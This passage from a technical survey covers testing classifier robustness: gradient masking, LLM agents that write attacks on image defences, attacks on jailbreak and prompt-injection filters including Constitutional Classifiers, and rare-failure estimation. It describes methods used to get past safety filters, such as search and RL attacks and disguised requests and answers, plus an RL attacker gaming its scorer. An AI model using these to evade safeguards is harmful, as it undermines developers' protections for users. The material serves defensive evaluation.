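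| Adversarial training | None found | 47% | Stands |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% | Stands |

The accuracies aren't comparable between rows because the datasets and limits differ. For instance, the accuracy originally claimed for cascade adversarial training was only 16%, at half the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

Masking can also undermine adversarial training. The accuracy of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. This is probably because the encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

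After 2018, researchers tested their own defences more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defences and circumvented every one, using only known techniques.

| Defence | Earlier result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
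| *The Odds are Odd* | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects none |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels | A median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough |
| New training loss with fixed centres | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% |
| Group of diverse networks | 48% accuracy | 0% |

An attack on the generative classifier and its detector succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. The other six defences (EMPIR, Temporal Dependency, Mixup Inference, ME-Net, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and Turning a Weakness into a Strength) also lost much of their claimed robustness.

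Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate for defences in general. But they published the result for every defence they had selected, and leading conferences had accepted all 13. A common mistake was to follow the advice to use an adaptive attack by reusing one that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

### What a clean checklist establishes

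Failing a check is strong evidence that a better attack exists, but passing is much weaker evidence that none does. Carlini and colleagues say the items on their own, longer checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy them all. For example, the published results for *The Odds are Odd* showed no clear warning sign, but its detector later failed to catch any adversarial examples.

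This can happen because most of the checks compare one attack with another, and both may miss the same failures. For example, a classifier might have a worst-case failure rate of 60%, while FGSM breaks 20% of images, a black-box attack 30% and PGD 35%. PGD reaches 100% when the perturbation size is unlimited. The attacks rank in the expected order in every comparison, but PGD's estimate of 35% is still 25 points too low.

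Developers can also apply the checks too loosely. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that its method passed three checks. For the large-perturbation check, it notes that accuracy falls as the limit grows, much as it does for an earlier defence called feature scattering. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) later applied a similar checklist to feature scattering and found signs of gradient masking. Resembling feature scattering therefore no longer counts in the newer defence's favour, though it doesn't show that the newer defence masks its gradients.

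Passing every check rules out some known mistakes, such as a gradient of zero or a search that gets stuck early. But the gap between the measured failure rate and the true one still depends on how hard someone has tried to break this particular defence.

### Automating the diagnosis

AUTO-ART, the testing program that Talluri published in April 2026, checks for gradient masking before it runs any attacks that need a lot of compute. It uses three signals: the average length of the loss gradient, the difference between white-box and black-box results, and how much the gradient changes when the program adds noise. It flags a classifier if at least two signals exceed their thresholds. It detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking, or 92%, with a stated 95% interval of 64% to 100%.

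Even that wide interval is probably too favourable. Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length so that the program would detect at least 92% of these same 12 cases, which means the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. All the classifiers were for CIFAR-10, and Talluri reports no false alarm rate. Among ten classifiers from a public ranking, the program flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. Talluri treats their low accuracy as consistent with masking, but they may simply be less robust.

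Another limitation is that the gradient-length signal triggers only when gradients are too long. In the one-pixel example the gradient is zero, so this signal would not trigger and both of the others would have to. The program may be useful for deciding which classifiers to examine first, but passing it shouldn't replace the comparisons above.

### Agents that write the attack

Nasr and colleagues recount that, for most image defences, the strongest test has been attack code that a person wrote for that specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own.

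The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the limit. It succeeds if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. This is an easier target than the near-zero robust accuracy that human experts often reach.

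The agent works in four stages. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 51 real defences, it got the classifier running in a usable form for 31 and obtained gradients for 22. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Most failures at the gradient stage involved a blocked step with no obvious smooth substitute. In one case the agent wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which is nonzero but useless for finding failures. When a defence had masked gradients, the agent never correctly identified a repair.

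Later that year, in the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results with a newer model and with several agents combined.

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

No scores for 2026 models appear to have been published. The team's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Sonnet 3.7, so the 37% probably understates what current agents can do. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised white-box attack algorithms stronger than over 30 existing methods. Agents can clearly automate attacks on some defences, but the benchmark doesn't show that they can replace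 an expert on the hard ones.

An agent's successful attack is much more informative about a classifier's failure rate than an unsuccessful one. When an attack succeeds, anyone can run the classifier on the altered images and confirm that it misclassifies them and that the alterations are within the limit. But agents' attacks often fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, none of the models in the first version of the benchmark broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

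## Attacking text classifiers with people, search and trained models

Gradient attacks find most of the known failures of image classifiers but are much less reliable on text, so testers also use search programs, language models trained to attack, and human attackers. Each can find failures that the others miss.

### Why gradients are a poor guide to words

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. If an attack replaces a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$, the gradient $g$ predicts that

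$$\text{change in loss} \approx g \cdot (e' - e).$$

This approximation is accurate only for small changes. An image attack can change a pixel from 107 to 108, but a text attack has to replace whole tokens, such as "knife" with "spoon", with no smaller steps in between. The actual loss after the replacement may therefore be very different from the predicted loss. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can change a language model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways.

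The attack also has to preserve the message's meaning. Changing "he cut his hand" to "he washed his hand" will lower an injury detector's score, but the new sentence describes no injury, so the detector is right to pass it. Because text has no good equivalent of a perturbation limit, someone has to check each altered message to see whether its meaning has changed.

Gradient attacks on text also need many queries. GCG, the best-known one, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. They used gradients against only one of the 12 defences they tested, and that attack succeeded 96% of the time. So gradient attacks on text can work, but a failed one is weak evidence of robustness.

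### Four sources of strong attacks

Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks, search, reinforcement learning and human attacks as versions of the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to propose more. In a gradient attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss to choose which inputs to propose.

In Nasr and colleagues' search attack, a language model proposes variations on earlier attempts, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best ones. If every attempt counted only as a failure, the search would be no better than guessing, so another language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10 to measure progress.

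Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it makes more attempts like those that scored well. Progress can be sudden. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker scored poorly until about midway through training, so a tester who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked. The attacker then came across a few partly successful attempts and improved quickly.

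People can change their whole approach after one informative failure, and they understand what a defence is meant to do. But they are slow and expensive, and their skill varies widely.

Automated attackers also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one test, the reinforcement learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

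### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research built a text classifier and measured both its failures on ordinary text and the effort needed to find others. Their system took three sentences from a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and the classifier, which had 304 million parameters, rejected those it scored as injurious. Injuries included illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but was not rejected.

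To preserve the quality of the stories, the team chose the strictest decision threshold at which people still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about half the time. They required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that rate to stay above 48%. At the resulting thresholds, the classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. It therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which would make most real filters impractical but mattered little here because the language model could always generate another sentence.

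The team then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier did not flag. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary training example for each attack example it added.

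| Training data | Attack examples added | Misses among 2,447 injurious test items | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories | | 2 | 25.5% |
| Plus manual attacks | 1,492 | 3 | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 | 27.8% |
| Plus rewrites made with the tool | 4,904 | 2 | 24.5% |

The test items came from ordinary stories and the generator, with no attacker involved, and the counts are too small to rank the four versions. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to the strict thresholds. The original classifier was already as reliable on ordinary text.

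To measure the effect on attackers, the team had contractors attack the classifiers without knowing which version they faced. Other contractors confirmed that each successful snippet was injurious. The table shows the average minutes per failure found, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
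| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

This doubling is a small gain in absolute terms. At 26 minutes per failure, one person could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The tool also cancelled most of the gain, since contractors who had it took only slightly longer to break the final classifier than unaided contractors took to break the original.

The final classifier caught most of the attacks that contractors had made against earlier versions, while attacks on the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that training removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

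However, milder failures are harder to judge. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attack snippets, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary test items. Some of the attackers' successes were therefore borderline cases that a slightly different definition of injury would have excluded.

The team also tried to automate the attacks by training a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, reasoning that one of the two must be wrong. But the disagreement often came from a false alarm rather than a missed injury, and the model's snippets became too similar to one another.

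### A retraction

Redwood's researchers later wrote that they regretted the optimistic tone of their original announcement, which had given a misleading impression of how much they had achieved. They had hoped for a classifier that, as far as they could tell, never failed, but adversarial training did not lower the failure rate on random samples or remove the worst failures.

After publishing the paper, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and found a snippet in which a character dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. The contractors had mostly produced ambiguous injuries, at the edge of the definition, because they were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. The average of 26 minutes therefore measures how long it takes to find a mild failure, and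 is little guide to blatant ones, which matter more.

The researchers also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors reused a few simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the rewrites. A classifier could learn to flag text that shows signs of those tactics and remain just as weak against attacks in a different style. Testers can check for this by keeping some kinds of attack out of the training data and using them only for testing.

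Another follow-up result suggests that the classifier had learned little about the injuries themselves. At a 50% threshold, it classified over 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked about two-thirds of them as injurious. The researchers thought the classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attack examples. They left open whether adversarial training can work, since a larger model, more frequent updates and more blatant training examples might have done better.

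### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developer prohibits, and others were meant to stop prompt injections. The defences included special instructions, extra training, filters, and checks that attackers weren't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates of 90% or more against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For example, a static attack set succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injections, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against MELON, which relies on a hidden check, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full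 knowledge of it.

Four of the 12 defences were filters, meaning classifiers designed to detect prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested them with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model carries out office and travel tasks with software tools. An attack succeeded only if it got past the filter and made the model perform the attacker's task. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and had access to the filter's confidence score. The table shows attack success rates with two language models behind the filters, and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

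| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how misleading a static attack set can be. The static attack never succeeded against this model, even with no filter, so anyone who added a filter and repeated the test would have seen a perfect score whether or not the filter worked.

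These rates are also lower bounds on the filters' own worst-case failure rates. The attack succeeds less often when PIGuard protects GPT-5 Mini because the language model doesn't follow some of the injections that the filter lets through. When the filter protected Gemini, the attack got past PIGuard in at least 71% of scenarios, so PIGuard's worst-case failure rate on this set is at least that high, whichever model it protects.

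PIGuard did best against the search, but with it in place Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay partially robust at a practical false positive rate. Many successful injections resembled routine office instructions, so a filter that blocked them would probably block many legitimate instructions too. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

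### People compared with search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search both attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

This comparison favours people because it sets one run of the search against everyone in the contest. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Several independent runs of the search might have narrowed the gap with the group, since its results vary a lot between runs.

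The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence in a contest like this. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. People made different numbers of attempts, and the contest rewarded them for shortening attacks that already worked, which added many similar successes to the count. The share of scenarios that at least one person broke is closer to a worst-case failure rate.

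### What the 12-defence results can support

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they expected to work best, which is the right way to look for failures. But because the attacks, benchmarks and definitions of success differed between defences, a defence with a 71% attack success rate is not necessarily stronger than one with 96%. They give the same warning about comparing their numbers and say they did not aim to rank the defences.

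The filter results come from only 80 scenarios, so a rate of 71% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The study also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can handle only some tasks, but without them the result, like the earlier one for 13 image defences, is not a failure rate for defences in general.

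The study still gives strong evidence that near-zero results from static attack sets are unreliable, and much weaker evidence about which defence is best.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has published some of the most extensive human tests of a text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier that screens users' requests and another that screens the model's answers as it writes them. Language models generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited topics. The system is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that obtain detailed answers to most prohibited questions in a field. The human test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

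Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. It explained the system's design to them, gave them ten prohibited questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if a language model judged that it contained at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards. Participants usually got one chance to revise a report after learning which of their answers had passed.

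Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and the participants' own estimates, which may be too high. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, but no report answered more than five with as much detail as the unprotected model.

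The grading could have overstated or understated how well the attacks worked. In many of the best reports, participants had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or elicited very long answers that collected points for loosely related facts. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers had found the grading easier to beat than the classifiers. But participants needed only half the full detail to earn their reward, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. Success also varied by question, with only four successful reports on one and more than 30 on another.

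One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers. A real attacker could still have exploited the error, so a failure rate for a deployed filter should come from tests of the whole system.

The biggest limitation was the false positive rate. The version that people attacked would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. With its classifiers, the language model blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The participants never attacked this second version, so their thousands of hours of testing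 apply only to the first.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports a different outcome from a public challenge in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration system. Four teams shared $55,000 for universal jailbreaks, near-universal ones or several narrower ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later beat Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated attack whose only feedback was whether the system had blocked each input.

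### The 2026 revision

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer to look innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Under two attacks that used broadly this kind of disguise, a Claude model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attack that gets past the classifier may therefore still produce unreliable answers, though the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

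Anthropic's main change was an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. To save computation, later versions ran a first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that needs more computation. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the language model's internal activity.

People attacked four versions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

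| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack elicited answers to all eight questions. The final version refused fewer requests than the oldest version, so its better result did not come from a stricter threshold.

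The improvement is plausible, but the counts are small. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the oldest, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two versions, replacing four of the eight questions, changing the rewards and giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria.

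A low rate among bounty participants also does not rule out failures that stronger attackers would find. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Automated attackers overtake the bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11.

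Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the automated system did better than people in 23 of 24 tests and found weaknesses in the classifiers within 48 hours. The system, called Anvil, is built on Claude and tied with people in the remaining test, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. In one of the human bounties, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

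A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues found that people as a group still beat their search attack. Anvil's results show that hundreds of hours of human effort without a severe failure are now weak evidence of a low worst-case failure rate. They don't rule out that people can still add something, because the two comparisons used different targets and bounty participants are not necessarily the best human attackers. A tester with access to a strong automated attacker should run it first and then ask skilled people to try the questions it could not break.

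## Estimating failure probabilities too small to sample

The failure probability is the chance that a classifier fails on an input drawn at random, rather than one chosen by an attacker. For a good classifier, it may be so low that a tester could try a million inputs without seeing a failure.

### What plain sampling can show

The obvious method is to draw $n$ inputs at random from the distribution, count the failures and divide by $n$. If there are none, the estimate is zero, but the true probability may not be. A classifier with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent inputs without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

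$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 30,000 inputs with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million inputs, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 in a million.

When a test finds a few failures, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, it includes every value of $p$ that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower. Redwood Research's injury classifier, which screened sentences added to stories, missed 2 of 2,447 injurious test items before adversarial training and 3 after the first round. Two misses give an interval of about 0.01% to 0.30%, and three give about 0.03% to 0.36%. The intervals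 overlap almost completely, so the test can't show whether training made the classifier better or worse on ordinary text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate, Redwood would have needed around 60,000 injurious items for each version.

Measuring a small probability precisely takes even more data. The relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and finding those takes about $100/p$ inputs. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million inputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 100 billion inputs for a probability of one in a billion.

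### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution and $r(x)$ its probability under the new one. Then

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}\left[\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right].$$

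Each input $x$ has weight $q(x)/r(x)$. The tester estimates the failure probability by adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of draws. The estimate is right on average as long as the new distribution can produce every failing input that the original one can.

Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and 10 of them fail, so the failure probability is one in 100,000. The tester suspects a group of 1,000 inputs that happens to contain all 10, and takes half of the draws from that group and half from everything else. On each draw, an input in the group now has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being drawn instead of 1 in a million, so its weight is 0.002. In 10,000 draws the tester can expect 50 failures, which gives an estimate of $50 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000$, or one in 100,000, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need 5 million draws for the same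 precision, and with 10,000 it would find no failures 90% of the time.

The method works much less well if the tester's suspicion is only half right. Suppose the group contains 5 of the 10 failing inputs and the others are scattered among the remaining 999,000. A run of 10,000 draws has only a 2.5% chance of including a scattered failure. In the other 97.5% of runs, the estimate is about half the true value, and the tester can't tell from the results that it is too low. When a run does include a scattered failure, that failure's weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 20 times the true value. The estimates are still correct on average over many runs, but a tester usually does only one run.

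If the group contains no failing inputs, the estimate will almost always be zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this makes importance sampling at least as hard as finding examples for adversarial training. An estimate of zero from a failed search is therefore no better evidence of safety than the failed search itself.

The best possible new distribution is the original one restricted to failing inputs. Every draw would then fail and have the same weight, $p$, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without knowing where the failures are, but a practical one should approximate it by making failures common and raising the probability of each by about the same factor.

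### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that shows how close an input is to making the classifier fail. For an image classifier, this can be the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the correct label. The score is negative when the classifier predicts the correct label, and the classifier fails when the score reaches zero. The procedure has five steps.

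1. Draw, say, 1,000 variants of an image from the stated distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach, or zero if that is lower. Record the share of variants that reach it.
3. Discard the variants below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Give each copy many small random changes, rejecting any change that takes its score below the level. An acceptance rule called Metropolis-Hastings keeps the copies in line with the original distribution.
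5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

If a tenth of the variants pass each of six levels, the failure probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The last share usually differs from a tenth because the last level must be exactly zero. If a tenth pass each of the first five levels and 40% pass the last, the failure probability is four in a million.

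With 1,000 variants and six levels, the relative error would be about 23% if step 4 made the copies fully independent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million inputs to match that error. With 100 small changes per copy, splitting takes about 500,000 runs of the classifier. For a failure probability of one in a billion, splitting needs only three more levels, or about 800,000 runs in total, while plain sampling would need about 12 billion inputs. In practice the copies stay somewhat alike, so the real error is larger.

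Webb adapted this procedure to neural networks. If no failing variant exists, the original procedure runs forever, because the level rises towards zero but never reaches it. Webb's version stops when the running product falls below a chosen cut-off and returns zero. The product can only fall, so a longer run could not have produced an estimate above the cut-off. A result of zero means the estimated probability is too small to matter here, but a failing variant may still exist.

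Webb's method could reproduce formal verification's answers on benchmark problems, and it also worked on networks too large for the verification methods of the time. Where failures existed, it estimated their probability accurately. It needs the network's scores but no gradients, and it also produces a varied set of failing inputs.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a test with a stated error rate. The test replaces only the lowest-scoring variant at each step. The tester chooses a critical probability, such as $10^{-10}$, and the network passes if no level reaches zero within a set number of steps. With two variants at a time, 64 steps keep the chance of wrongly passing a network at or below 1%. At about 50 runs of the network per step, the test takes around 3,200 runs. Plain sampling would need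 46 billion inputs without a failure to support the same claim.

The number of steps grows with $\log(1/p)$ rather than $1/p$, which makes it feasible to test for such small probabilities. With only two variants, however, the estimate of $p$ is very rough, so the method is useful only as a pass-or-fail test. The 1% figure also depends on each replacement being independent of the variant it came from, which is only approximately true after 50 small changes.

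Both versions depend on a score that rises as inputs get closer to a failure. If a classifier fails only on one exact pattern of pixels, and images that nearly match the pattern score no higher than others, the surviving copies will gather elsewhere and the estimate will be too low. Gradient attacks have a similar weakness, so a reassuring result from either method warrants equal caution.

### Rare outputs of small language models

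Splitting suits images because a pixel can change slightly. Text is harder, as it was for gradient attacks, because a token can only be swapped for another. Wu and Hilton compared several estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, in which each token is independent of the others. For each distribution, they estimated how often the model would rank a target token as the most likely next token. Like a classifier's mistake, this is a rare yes-or-no property of a network's output, so the same methods apply.

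The reference values came from running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The 256 tokens chosen as targets had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Each estimator could then use only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no hits.

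Two of the methods used importance sampling. One chose tokens separately at each position in the text, favouring those that, according to the gradient, raised the target's logit. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, with steps borrowed from GCG, a gradient-based attack on text. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations and didn't require finding an input that produced the target token. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of artificial samples that would produce the target token. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

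Both importance sampling methods had lower errors than QLD, which did better than the bell curve method. The bell curve method barely improved on a constant guess, which Wu and Hilton used to represent plain sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, the position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. Results varied a lot between the eight distributions.

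Extrapolation is still worth pursuing because it can work when a search can't. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. It is unknown whether real classifiers have failures of this kind. QLD's weakness is that uncorrelated parts needn't be independent, so some of the artificial samples may combine activations that never occur together.

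### What an error should cost

The ranking of estimators depends partly on how testers score their errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, which for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference values. Someone testing a real system has no reference values, so they can't make this adjustment.

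Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the perturbation limit) limits the penalty for an estimate of zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. It penalizes underestimates more when $\alpha$ is above 1.5 and overestimates more when $\alpha$ is below 1.5. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives the Itakura-Saito loss. If $\alpha$ stays at 2 and $\varepsilon$ is a thousandth of the true probability, the loss is about 990 for an estimate of zero and less than 7 for an estimate ten times too low.

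They also applied splitting to the model's activations, copying and adjusting activation vectors instead of texts. Like pixels, these vectors can change by small amounts. A smooth distribution fitted to activations from ordinary random inputs keeps them realistic. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest existing one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

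For a safety filter, it makes sense to penalize underestimates heavily, since a missed risk usually does more harm than an unnecessary investigation. But QLD's advantage under that penalty comes from its bias and would disappear if overestimates were penalized heavily. With splitting in activation space, the fitted distribution may also be wrong in the rare region that matters, and a positive estimate doesn't come with a text that causes the output, so nobody can check it by running the model.

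### Rare answers to a fixed request

Several other methods from 2026 keep the input fixed and estimate the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it might refuse a request 9,999 times and then comply once. This probability matters when users can resubmit a request, and it determines how many harmful answers a classifier on the model's output has to catch.

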